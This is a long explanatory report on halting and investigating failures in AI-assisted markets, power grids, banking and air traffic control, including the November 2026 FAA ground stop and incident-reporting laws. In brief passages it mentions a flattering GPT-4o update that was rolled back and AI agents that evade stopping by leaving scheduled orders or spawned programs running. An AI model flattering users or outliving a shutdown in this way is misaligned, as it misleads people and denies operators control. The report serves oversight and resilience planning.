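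On 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in Asian markets, these limits triggered 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, were especially affected that morning. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted pauses in 302 of 1,569 ETFs and found that heavy trading and a shortage of waiting orders had both contributed.

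The ETFs were also hard to value because nearly half of the shares they held had not begun trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Suppose an ETF holds 100 stocks in equal value, and the 55 that are trading have fallen 5%. If the other 45 might open anywhere between unchanged and 15% down, the ETF could be worth between 2.75% and 9.5% less than the day before. A cautious buyer would bid near the bottom of that range, which could push the ETF's price to the edge of its own band.

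ICI, the investment funds' trade body, pointed out that some halts came within a minute of trading opening or reopening. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that differences between the exchanges' procedures made the problems worse. Each halt protected investors from trading at an extreme price, but hundreds of them together removed the prices that other traders needed. Regulators designing a halt for one part of a market should therefore check what the other parts will use in place of the missing prices.

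### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues describe what followed in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 pm. Trading resumed at 1:27, and by 1:33 the market had closed for the day. On 7 January trading first halted at 9:42 am, and the market closed for the day at 9:58, about a minute after trading had resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker from 8 January.

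Many commentators blamed the "magnet effect", in which an approaching halt makes people sell sooner, which brings the halt closer. Suppose an investor needs cash by the evening. Selling everything immediately, rather than gradually, costs an extra 0.5%, while being stuck with the shares overnight would cost 2%. The investor should then sell immediately if the chance of the market closing is above 25%. As other investors do the same, the price falls and that chance rises. If a halt would last only 15 minutes and being stuck would cost 0.2%, the investor has no reason to rush even if the halt is certain.

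This suggests that China's second threshold did more damage than its first, because after the 15-minute halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop everyone from trading until the next day. Something similar happened in the United States in October 1997, when a 30-minute halt after a 4.5% fall led to a second wave of selling that closed the market 24 minutes after it reopened. US exchanges then raised their thresholds.

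China's thresholds were also low for such a volatile market. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, notes that these thresholds would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone. It adds that investors were also selling because a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire. A spokesman for China's regulator said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

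### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

The magnet effect is hard to measure because a market gets closer to a circuit breaker by falling, and markets become more volatile as they fall anyway. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose as US futures prices approached a threshold. This fits their model of the magnet effect, but it might have happened without a breaker.

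Jian and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the four Chinese days with an earlier period that had no breaker but included a similar fall. Sudden price jumps became more likely near the threshold only when the breaker was in force. Demand for immediate trades rose, while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same. But neither general volatility nor the chance of a further price drop increased, and the evidence comes from one extraordinary week.

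*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) gives some further support, using data from the same week on a small group of Chinese shares that reached their individual price ceilings. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold as the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

By contrast, Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied interruptions in single shares and found that trading slowed near the threshold, whether or not the exchange had published the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges also found that US traders held back just before the March 2020 halts. The Working Group's argument against a magnet effect is weaker because it relies on prices continuing to fall after the 7% halt, and the effect is about what people do before a halt.

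Most of this evidence is consistent with the investor's calculation above. Short halts with widely spaced thresholds seem to cause little rushing, while a nearby threshold that closes the market for the day can cause a lot. *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which breakers could have perverse effects when investors had poor information. An exchange that halts trading because of a suspected AI fault should therefore tell investors what it knows before it reopens.

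### Stopping one firm's program

A kill switch lets a firm stop its own trading without closing the market. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once.

Knight Capital's faulty program kept trading for 45 minutes, mostly because staff tried to repair it without stopping it first. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 emails mentioning the disabled Power Peg function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alarms and nobody acted on them. A limit that cut the program's connection to the market after, say, $20 million of unexplained purchases would have stopped the trading even if nobody understood the fault.

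Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. Suppose a program buys £50 million of futures and is due to sell £50 million of shares to balance them. If a manager stops it after it has sold only £20 million of shares, the firm still has £30 million at risk, and a 5% fall in the market would cost it £1.5 million. Traders might hesitate to stop a program for that reason, so the bonus of the person with the switch should not depend on the traders' profits.

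An AI agent can be harder to stop than a conventional program because it may have scheduled orders or started other programs that continue without it. The firm should therefore block orders where they leave its systems and cancel the agent's access keys.

### Load shedding

When a grid suddenly loses generation, relays can disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest. On the 30 GW grid from the earlier example, losing 1.5 GW would bring frequency down to 49 Hz in about 2.4 seconds if nothing else responded. Disconnecting 5% of demand, also 1.5 GW, would then stop the fall. Control room operators can also order cuts manually when a shortage develops slowly.

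When two large generators in Britain failed almost together on 9 August 2019, relays disconnected about a million customers, as designed, and the network companies restored power within an hour. The railways took much longer to recover because the low grid frequency had shut down some trains of one type, and some of those needed a technician to restart them.

Load shedding can also make a shortage worse if it disconnects the wrong customers. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power companies cut off some gas equipment because its owners had not registered it as critical. That equipment supplied fuel to power stations, so the cuts reduced generation further. In Iberia, as described earlier, disconnecting customers could not fix a voltage problem.

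### Going back to an earlier version

Rolling back to earlier software is often the quickest fix after a bad update, provided that the update caused the problem and the old version still works with the systems around it. Knight's rollback failed because the old code mishandled the new orders. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, but that did little for computers that had already crashed.

To roll back a learned model, operators need to restore more than its parameters. A fraud-screening model may depend on written instructions, reference documents, and a program that prepares its inputs. If engineers restore last month's model but leave this month's input format in place, the model may misread every payment. The supplier may also have retired the earlier version, or the update may have closed a security flaw that the rollback would reopen.

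In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company first changed the model's written instructions as a partial remedy, then took about a day to restore the previous version everywhere. That delay was acceptable for a chatbot, but a payment system would need a backup to take over within minutes.

### Market-wide guardrails for faulty AI

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails to restrict or halt all trading if faulty AI models set off a "market meltdown". She did not say what would trigger the guardrails or who would operate them. According to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, the speech marked a possible shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were sufficient. In January, a committee of MPs had criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct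 Authority (FCA) for a "wait-and-see approach", Computer Weekly reported.

Circuit breakers already halt trading after a large fall in prices, whatever the cause. A new guardrail would improve on them only if it acted earlier or stopped the faulty models while letting other trading continue.

South Korea's "sidecar" rule is the closest precedent for stopping only automated systems. When futures on the KOSPI 200 share index move by at least 5% for one minute, the exchange suspends program trading in that direction for five minutes. After a fall, it blocks automated selling but allows automated buying. Ordinary orders from individual investors and trading in futures continue. The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026) reported 43 sidecars on the main market by 30 July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. The exchange was still using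 them in late November, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

On 28 and 29 July, prices kept falling after the sidecar until they triggered the full market breaker. Five minutes without automated selling clearly couldn't stop a broad sell-off, though the sidecars may still have made some difference, since they occur only on bad days. Critics say that orders pile up during the pause and that traders rush to sell before it begins. Frequent pauses also give machine-learning models more examples from which they could learn to sell just before prices reach the threshold, though nobody has shown that they do so. The United States introduced a sidecar in 1988 and abandoned it in 1999.

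Letting automated buying continue is a sensible feature, because in the earlier example, models that bought during a fall limited it to 2.5% instead of 10%. A guardrail that stopped every model but let people keep trading would remove those buyers. Regulators would also have to decide which programs count as AI, since many combine learned models with conventional code.

### What a guardrail would have to measure

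To act before prices fall, a guardrail would need other signs of trouble.

| Warning sign | Who can see it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting buy orders are disappearing | Each exchange, for its own market | A combined live view of shares, futures and funds |
| Many firms begin selling in the same pattern | Exchanges for their own members, regulators across markets | Regulators receive most of the identifying records a day late |
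| The sellers use the same model or data | The firms and their suppliers | A current register of models and versions |
| Buying programs are close to switching off | Each firm | Any duty to report the price at which they stop |

The first sign is the most practical. On the day of the flash crash, waiting buy orders in the main futures market had more than halved before the steepest fall began. Research also supports looking beyond the size of a price fall. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, propose a breaker that becomes stricter as a liquidity shortage becomes more likely. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level.

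But liquidity also disappears on days when nothing is wrong. When Korea's exchange opened an evening session in September 2026, price moves triggered its limits on individual shares 1,637 times in four hours. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut* attributes this mainly to thin trading, in which even small orders could move prices sharply.

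False alarms would be a serious problem for any early trigger. Suppose one trading day in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of those days but also goes off on 1% of the others. Over 1,000 days it would produce about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be real. If each alarm closed the market, investors would soon want the monitor switched off.

An early alarm should therefore set off something milder than a halt. The exchange could reduce the maximum order size, or allow trading only within a narrow price band for five minutes, as Hong Kong does for large shares. It could keep the full halt for the existing price thresholds. A milder response would also give supervisors time to phone the firms involved and ask what their models are doing. None of the signs in the table can prove that a model is faulty, because a sound model may sell heavily on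 bad news.

### Running the service another way

When a system is halted, its work falls to people or to another system. If people take over, the limit is usually how many are available. If a model makes 400 routine decisions an hour and a trained person can make 20, four people can handle only a fifth of the work. The operator should decide beforehand which work takes priority, because staff will have little time to argue about it during a failure.

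A simpler controller can handle the full volume, but less accurately. A grid operator might replace its learned demand forecast with the demand on a similar recent day, adjusted for temperature. If the learned model's typical error is 2% and the simple method's is 5%, the error on a 30 GW grid grows from 0.6 to 1.5 GW, so operators need about 0.9 GW more in reserve. They can be sure of those figures only if they run the simple method alongside the model on ordinary days and record its errors.

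Another institution can sometimes take over basic functions. Breeden asked whether banks need this kind of "enhanced recovery" and gave Ukraine's Power Banking programme as an example. Under that programme, launched in 2022, banks keep a shared network of branches open during blackouts, using generators and backup communications, and serve one another's customers.

Power Banking deals with a loss of electricity, when the banks' records are still intact. After a cyberattack or a faulty AI agent, a second bank serving the first bank's customers might not know how much money they have, but it could still pay out small sums. If 2 million customers each withdraw £100 and 3% of them turn out not to have the money, the shortfall is £6 million, which is small compared with the harm of leaving 2 million people without cash. This works only if the second bank doesn't depend on the same failed model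 or cloud provider and has enough spare capacity to serve twice as many people.

Her other suggestion, rebuilding core systems on empty machines, suits cases where nobody can trust the installed software. It takes longer, so a bank would need a way to make urgent payments in the meantime.

### How skills fade, and how drills show it

People get worse at tasks that a machine usually does for them. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. Power-grid and trading staff may likewise remember how to enter a switching command or place an order, but have lost the habit of working out which command or order is needed.

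People may also lose skill when they work with learned models. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors at four Polish clinics had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22% of examinations, compared with 28% before the AI was introduced. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the decline. The decline is still worrying because it took only a few months.

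Operators can measure how well staff work without the model by switching it off for part of a quiet shift, with a second team ready to step in. They should record how long staff take to notice a problem, how many decisions they complete and how many are wrong, then repeat the drill a few months later. Warning staff in advance makes part of the test unreliable, since they will read the manual beforehand. New employees need particular attention because they may never have done the job without the model.

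Drills also uncover faults in the halting procedure itself. In 2019, US exchanges prepared to rehearse the morning after a 20% market fall, a drop that has never triggered the breaker. According to the Working Group, the exchanges found that the main exchanges planned to reopen in different ways and that a shared data system would have rejected some closing prices sent during the halt. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the month of the four real halts. The group later recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one test a year.

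### When stopping does more harm than the fault

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot, a conventional system, switched off because the speed readings were no longer reliable. The readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. All 228 people on board died. The autopilot was right to disconnect, but this left the flying to a crew that airlines had not trained for the situation.

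Switching off a faulty model can cause more delay than leaving it on if staff aren't used to working without it. Suppose a fault in an ambulance service's model sends 3 in every 100 ambulances to the wrong address, delaying each by 20 minutes, or 60 minutes in total. If staff switch the model off and are so out of practice with paper maps that every call takes 4 minutes longer, the total delay per 100 calls rises to 400 minutes. With regular drills, the extra time might be only 30 seconds a call, or 50 minutes in total, so switching off would be better.

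The manager should not rely on averages alone if the fault mainly affects the most urgent calls or is getting worse. If the manager can't tell how bad the fault will become, it is usually better to shut the model down and accept the known delay. A middle course may also be possible, such as keeping the model running while a dispatcher reads each address back to the caller. The service should work out these choices before a failure and give the duty manager the authority to act on them, because convening a committee would take too long.

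## Finding out whether a model caused the failure

Once a fallback is running the service, engineers want to repair the halted system and restart it. Both steps can destroy evidence. A restart clears the computer's working memory, and a repair overwrites the settings the system had when it failed. So engineers should save the evidence first, which takes little effort if they have planned for it.

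Investigators need to establish whether the model produced a harmful output and whether that output caused the failure. A model can make a serious mistake five minutes before a blackout without causing it.

### The investigation, step by step

Suppose a bank uses a machine learning model to screen payments for fraud. At 2:05 pm the model starts rejecting a third of all payments. Customers switch to a second payment network, which becomes very slow. The bank replaces the model with a simple rule that blocks only unusually large payments.

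Before anyone repairs the model, the bank should copy everything needed to restore this exact version, along with the settings that control randomness. The logs should hold the inputs exactly as the model received them, because the program that prepares them may have turned a blank field into a zero. For an AI agent, the logs should also include every command it sent and every reply it received. If each payment's record takes 5 kilobytes and the bank handles 2 million payments a day, a month of records takes up about 300 gigabytes, which fits on one cheap disk.

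If the model runs on several servers, engineers can disconnect one from the network and leave it running untouched. If a supplier hosts the model, the bank has to immediately ask the supplier to freeze the version, since suppliers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Somebody independent should also hold a copy of the evidence, because the bank and the supplier may blame each other.

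The investigators then build a timeline, starting weeks before the alarm, because an earlier change may have done no harm until something else set it off. Clocks on different machines show different times, so the investigators align them using an event that both machines recorded. Suppose the second network logged its slowdown at 2:05:20, but its clock was 40 seconds fast. The slowdown then began at 2:04:40, before the model had rejected anything. The model can't have started it, though it may have made it worse. A timeline is the quickest way to rule out a model as the cause, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works.

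Next, the investigators replay the recorded inputs through the preserved model on computers with no connection to live payments. If the model rejects the same payments again, they change one thing at a time, for example by going back to last week's version or correcting a suspicious field.

They also need to know whether the failure would have happened without the model. Suppose a data feed began sending wrong exchange rates at 2:04. The investigators can simulate the afternoon with the model or the simple rule, and with wrong or correct rates. The results distinguish three explanations:

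| Simulated run | The feed alone is the cause | The failure needs both | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, wrong rates (the real afternoon) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Model, correct rates | Works | Works | Fails |
| Simple rule, wrong rates | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Simple rule, correct rates | Works | Works | Works |

In the last column, the failure stops only when both the model and the wrong rates are removed. An investigator who removes only the model sees the failure continue and wrongly rules the model out. Removing only the wrong rates leads to the same mistake about the feed.

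Finally, the investigators look for shared dependencies by asking who else used the same model, feed or update. If nine other banks ran the same version that afternoon without trouble, the version can't be the whole explanation. But if three of them failed within the same ten minutes, the supplier's record of recent changes is the obvious place to look.

An outside investigator needs permission to do all this. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a US government agency should be able to question a suspect model extensively and have some access to its internal workings. Ortega concedes that tools for examining those workings could not reliably recover the reason for a given output. Asking a language model why it acted doesn't reliably reveal the reason either, because its answer is new text that may not match what happened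 inside the model. Investigators therefore depend mostly on repeated experiments.

### Why replay may not settle the matter

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. Saving the random settings helps to reproduce an action, but a busy server may do its arithmetic in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences occasionally change the output.

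If a model takes a harmful action with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing no harmful action in $n$ replays is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the probability $p$ that the model takes the harmful action is 1 in 200 per replay, there is a 61% chance that a hundred replays will not reproduce it. Investigators would need about 600 replays to bring that chance below 5%. Yet a model that makes 400 such decisions an hour would take the harmful action about twice an hour in service. As a rule of thumb, $n$ replays without the harmful action rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about $3/n$.

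If a harmful action recurs, that proves the model is capable of it, but investigators need the original log to prove that the model took that action during the failure.

Replay is also less reliable when a model's outputs affect its later inputs. If investigators replace a trading model with one that sells half as much, the recorded prices are wrong for the rest of the test, because prices would have moved differently. Investigators then have to simulate how other traders would have reacted, and experts can disagree about that for years, as they did over the 2010 flash crash despite having a record of every trade.

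Two models that respond to each other can each pass a replay test against the other's recorded outputs, because a recording can't react. Investigators therefore have to run the models together many times, varying the delays between them. If a model keeps learning while in use, they also need a copy saved before the failure, because the model will have changed by the time they examine it.

For systems like these, a yes or no is less informative than a pair of rates. Suppose the failure occurs in 38 of 200 simulated runs with the model and in 2 of 200 without it, or 19% against 1%. If the simulation is realistic and the model never prevents a failure, about 95% of the failures with the model would not have happened without it:

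$$\frac{19-1}{19} \approx 0.95$$

### The air traffic shutdown of 13 November 2026

As far as anyone has established, a conventional network failure grounded flights across the United States in November 2026. It is still a good case for practising the procedure because the parties gave conflicting explanations for weeks.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control. A contractor, L3Harris, operates the network that links its radars, radio sites and control centres, and has been replacing old copper lines with optical fibre. The conversion uses devices made by Juniper, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), to connect older equipment to the new lines. Much of the network still relied on 25-year-old Cisco routers.

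On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a Juniper device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician returned on Friday 13 November. According to WHDH, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House committee on 1 December that the new fibre line had a fault the technician didn't know about, which prevented the device from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line.

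At about 3:30 pm Eastern Time, communications and radar feeds became unstable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. At times the trouble affected both the main and backup lines. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA measured roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A modern network could easily handle that rate of 200 to 250 a second, but the device was broadcasting, so many routers had to process each message. If 250 attempts a second reach 100 old routers, they have to process 25,000 a second between them.

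The FAA stopped departures at 3:54 pm and allowed them again at 8:15, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA gave the order. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and every aircraft landed safely. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the stop had not directly caused all of them.

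Staff at the Indianapolis centre noticed the problem first, far from its source in Arkansas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*. Technicians eventually identified two sites that were flooding the network, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris blocked both, and the network stabilised. Blocking them was in effect a live test of whether the failure would continue without them, and the result remains the strongest evidence in the case. It did not explain why the two sites had flooded the network.

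The Amarillo device is the more puzzling of the two because L3Harris had installed it as a replacement about three weeks earlier, but it began flooding the network only when the El Dorado device came on. A test of the Amarillo device alone might well have found nothing wrong, for the same reason that two interacting models can each pass replay.

### Precautions before anyone knew the cause

The FAA switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other Juniper devices and stopped installing new ones. The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026) reported that the agency had turned the devices off altogether. That was probably a misunderstanding, because Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said on television that officials had "stopped their ability to broadcast" (quoted in AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage*). The difference matters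 when judging the response, because disabling one function disrupts much less than shutting down dozens of devices.

The FAA also said it would reconsider when it does routine maintenance at remote sites. When asked why the work was done on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy told senators the department had expected a failure at such a remote site to have little or no effect on national airspace.

Precautions like these can interfere with an investigation. If engineers change a setting on 60 devices without first saving the old values, nobody can see how each device was set before.

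### How the explanations changed

| Date | Who | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Bedford | A faulty installation, a faulty configuration or a bad router |
| 15 November | FAA | A flood of connection attempts, apparently from two sites, with the root cause still under investigation |
| Mid-November | HPE | The device worked as the installer had configured it |
| 17 November | Duffy | No clarity yet on the root cause |
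| 30 November | L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse |
| 1 December | Bedford | A bad installation, forced through on a faulty fibre line |
| 2 December | Duffy | The contractor misconfigured a sound router, and messages went round in a loop |

The Wall Street Journal saw Cisco's own analysis and described it in an article that Hindustan Times also ran, as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco concluded that L3Harris had put devices with an active broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, when they belonged at its centre. It also said L3Harris prolonged the shutdown by being slow to detect the instability.

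Most of these accounts fit one chain of events. A faulty line prevented normal configuration, the technician went ahead anyway, a broadcasting feature sent messages across the network, old routers couldn't handle them, and nobody spotted the source quickly. The parties disagree mainly about which of these to call the root cause, and each has an interest in the answer. L3Harris billed the FAA $950 million in the 2026 fiscal year. HPE and Cisco want to protect the reputation of their equipment. The government was asking Congress for $50 billion, which looks more justified if old technology is to blame. Senate Democrats rightly said in a letter on 17 November that identifying the device that failed does not establish why it failed.

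A laboratory could also resolve a disagreement about whether the two types of router are compatible. L3Harris says they aren't, while Duffy and Cisco say they work together if integrated properly. Engineers could connect both types and try the broadcasting feature on and off, with a sound line and with a faulty one. If the flood appears only with the feature on and the line faulty, both were necessary. But a test with a few routers might not reproduce a flood across a national network. HPE's chief executive has said the device didn't need the broadcasting feature, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*. If so, leaving the feature off would have prevented the shutdown, and the device would still have done its job.

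Officials pointed out that technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble. That suggests the device alone doesn't cause a flood, but the record is too short to rule out an occasional failure. If one installation in 100 went wrong in this way, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing no failures in 68 installations. The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, so that rate would mean about 36 failures.

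L3Harris said it had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change, but HPE said it had received no such request. The Wall Street Journal's sources said L3Harris had asked Cisco, which would explain the apparent contradiction.

### The dispute over the logs

Three weeks after the shutdown, the government and its contractor, L3Harris, disagreed about whether investigators had the logs they needed. Duffy told senators on 2 December, "I can't get the logs because they own it" (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*). L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access, and that agency officials had begun reviewing the logs at the company's headquarters on 14 November (KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports both sides). Both statements could be true if officials could read the logs there but not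 take a copy away.

Bedford said the FAA had also been unable to interview the technician. The devices went to an L3Harris laboratory for tests, and FAA staff took part. Testing a suspect device at the company that installed it gives people reason to doubt the result, even if the work is honest.

An operator can avoid most of this with a contract that requires the contractor to send it a live copy of the logs and make staff available for interviews, and that names an independent laboratory in advance. The operator would need the same terms from a company that supplies a learned model, plus a right to the exact version in use.

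The findings were still preliminary when Bedford testified, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. On 2 December Duffy asked the transportation department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's own oversight, as MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports.

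### Was an AI tool involved?

The timing looked suspicious because the FAA had extended an AI tool called SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres on 10 November, three days before the shutdown. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather and flight paths, to predict congestion. Specialists near Washington use it to make recommendations, which the FAA's command centre passes to controllers. SMART itself does not control aircraft. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that officials and the tool's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection.

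The first official statement was weak evidence by itself because it came on the day of the shutdown, before anyone knew why the network had failed. Stronger evidence came later, when L3Harris blocked two sites that had nothing to do with SMART and the network recovered. L3Harris, HPE and Cisco would all benefit if someone else's product were to blame, yet none has publicly blamed SMART. Earlier failures also make an ordinary mistake more likely. The transportation department's inspector general traced a 2009 outage to a router that a technician had misconfigured. In 2023, when people feared a cyberattack, the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files (Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*).

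SMART is therefore very unlikely to have caused the shutdown. The remaining possibility is that its data streams added traffic to the same network, which an investigator could check by comparing traffic before and after 10 November.

### Six large outages in a week

Microsoft's email service failed shortly before the air traffic shutdown. JPMorgan Chase's banking services went down the following Monday, and Apple, Marriott and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages on Tuesday. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports that Microsoft blamed a hidden defect that appeared under certain loads, JPMorgan a software bug, Apple an internal update and the NSA a problem during routine maintenance.

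Several experts doubted that this was chance. T.J. Marlin, head of Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency, possibly AI. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent very unlikely but would not rule it out. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked how companies could know it wasn't a cyberattack if they didn't know the cause.

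On 18 November, Rob Karas, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said his team had compared the previous week's network outages with those of the 52 weeks before and found only a small increase (MeriTalk, 2026). This is evidence against a cause that was breaking systems everywhere, such as a serious fault in a widely used update. It is weaker evidence against a cause that affected only a few large organisations. For example, if there are normally 500 outages of all sizes a week, six more would raise the total by 1.2%.

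To judge whether six *major* outages in a week are surprising, we need to know how many are normal. As an illustration, suppose there are two a week on average and they happen independently. The standard formula for rare events, the Poisson distribution, gives the chance of six or more in a given week:

$$P(N \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \frac{e^{-2}\,2^k}{k!} \approx 1.7\%$$

That sounds like strong evidence of a common cause. But a year has 52 weeks, and the chance that at least one of them has six or more is

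$$1 - (1-0.0166)^{52} \approx 58\%$$

So a week like this would occur in more than half of all years with no common cause at all. The result depends heavily on the assumed average:

| Normal number of major outages a week | Chance of six or more in a given week | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 58% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 99% |

Nobody has published a reliable count of major outages, partly because people decide what counts as major only after a bad week has drawn their attention. An NSA maintenance problem, for example, might not have made the news a month earlier. Calling such a week "improbable" therefore means little until someone defines a major outage and applies that definition to past years.

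The 1.7% is the chance that coincidence alone would produce such a cluster in a given week, not the chance that an observed cluster was a coincidence. Suppose a hidden common cause takes down six or more large services in one week out of 500. Over those 500 weeks, chance alone would produce about eight such clusters and the common cause would produce one. On these made-up figures, about one cluster in nine would have a common cause, which is enough to justify a check.

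The check is the same search for shared dependencies that the bank would make. Each of the six organisations would list the updates it installed in the two weeks before its outage and the suppliers and AI tools involved. Someone with access to all six lists would then compare them. Pressure to install security patches quickly could have contributed to several failures even if no two involved the same patch. The published explanations describe different faults, but most are only one sentence long, so they can't rule out a shared supplier.

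### Laws that require incident reports

A regulator can compare failures only if it hears about them. Four laws in Europe and the United States cover parts of the problem.

| Law | Who must report | Main deadline | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, trading venues and other financial firms | Normally 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | 17 January 2025 |
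| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | When CISA's final rule takes effect |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most heavily trained AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |

Article 73 of the AI Act may require a provider to report on an incident before anyone has a duty to keep the evidence. A law amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Its text on EUR-Lex postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter. For the group of high-risk systems that includes safety components in power and water supply, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the duty to report seems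 to have begun on 2 August 2026 as planned. The postponed sections would require systems to record events automatically and companies to keep those logs. They also contain the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until they apply.

Under the 2024 wording of *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. If the air traffic shutdown had involved a system under this rule, a provider that learned of it at once would have had to report by 15 November, when the FAA was still saying that the root cause was under investigation. The Act accepts an incomplete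 first report because the cause may still be unknown at the deadline. It also forbids the provider to alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause before telling the authorities, which helps protect evidence.

Many of these failures would go unreported under Article 73. A disruption of critical infrastructure is a serious incident under the Act only if it is "irreversible", so a power cut that ends after four hours may not qualify unless it also injures people or does serious damage. Trading models are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. And a provider that doesn't suspect its model may never file a report.

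DORA covers more failures, because a financial firm has to report any major technology failure, whatever its cause, and later submit a final report on the root cause. However, the standard form sorts causes into broad groups such as human error and system malfunction, so a failure caused by a faulty model could be recorded only as a system malfunction. If a hundred trading models all sold at once while every computer involved worked normally, the event would not appear in DORA reports.

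CIRCIA mainly covers attacks. Under its definition, an incident must put a system or its information at risk "without lawful authority", so a mistake by an authorised technician would probably fall outside it, as would a bad decision by a model that the operator had installed properly. CISA published a draft of the detailed rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and then aimed for May 2026. The reporting deadlines don't bind anyone until the final rule takes effect, so operators should confirm the rule's status with CISA before relying on them.

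SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, far more than anyone needs to forecast electricity demand or screen payments. Even for models above that threshold, it covers only a short list of extreme events, such as a loss of control that injures someone. An ordinary error that cut power to a city for an evening would probably not count. The reporting duty also falls on the developer, which may never learn that an operator's failure involved its model.

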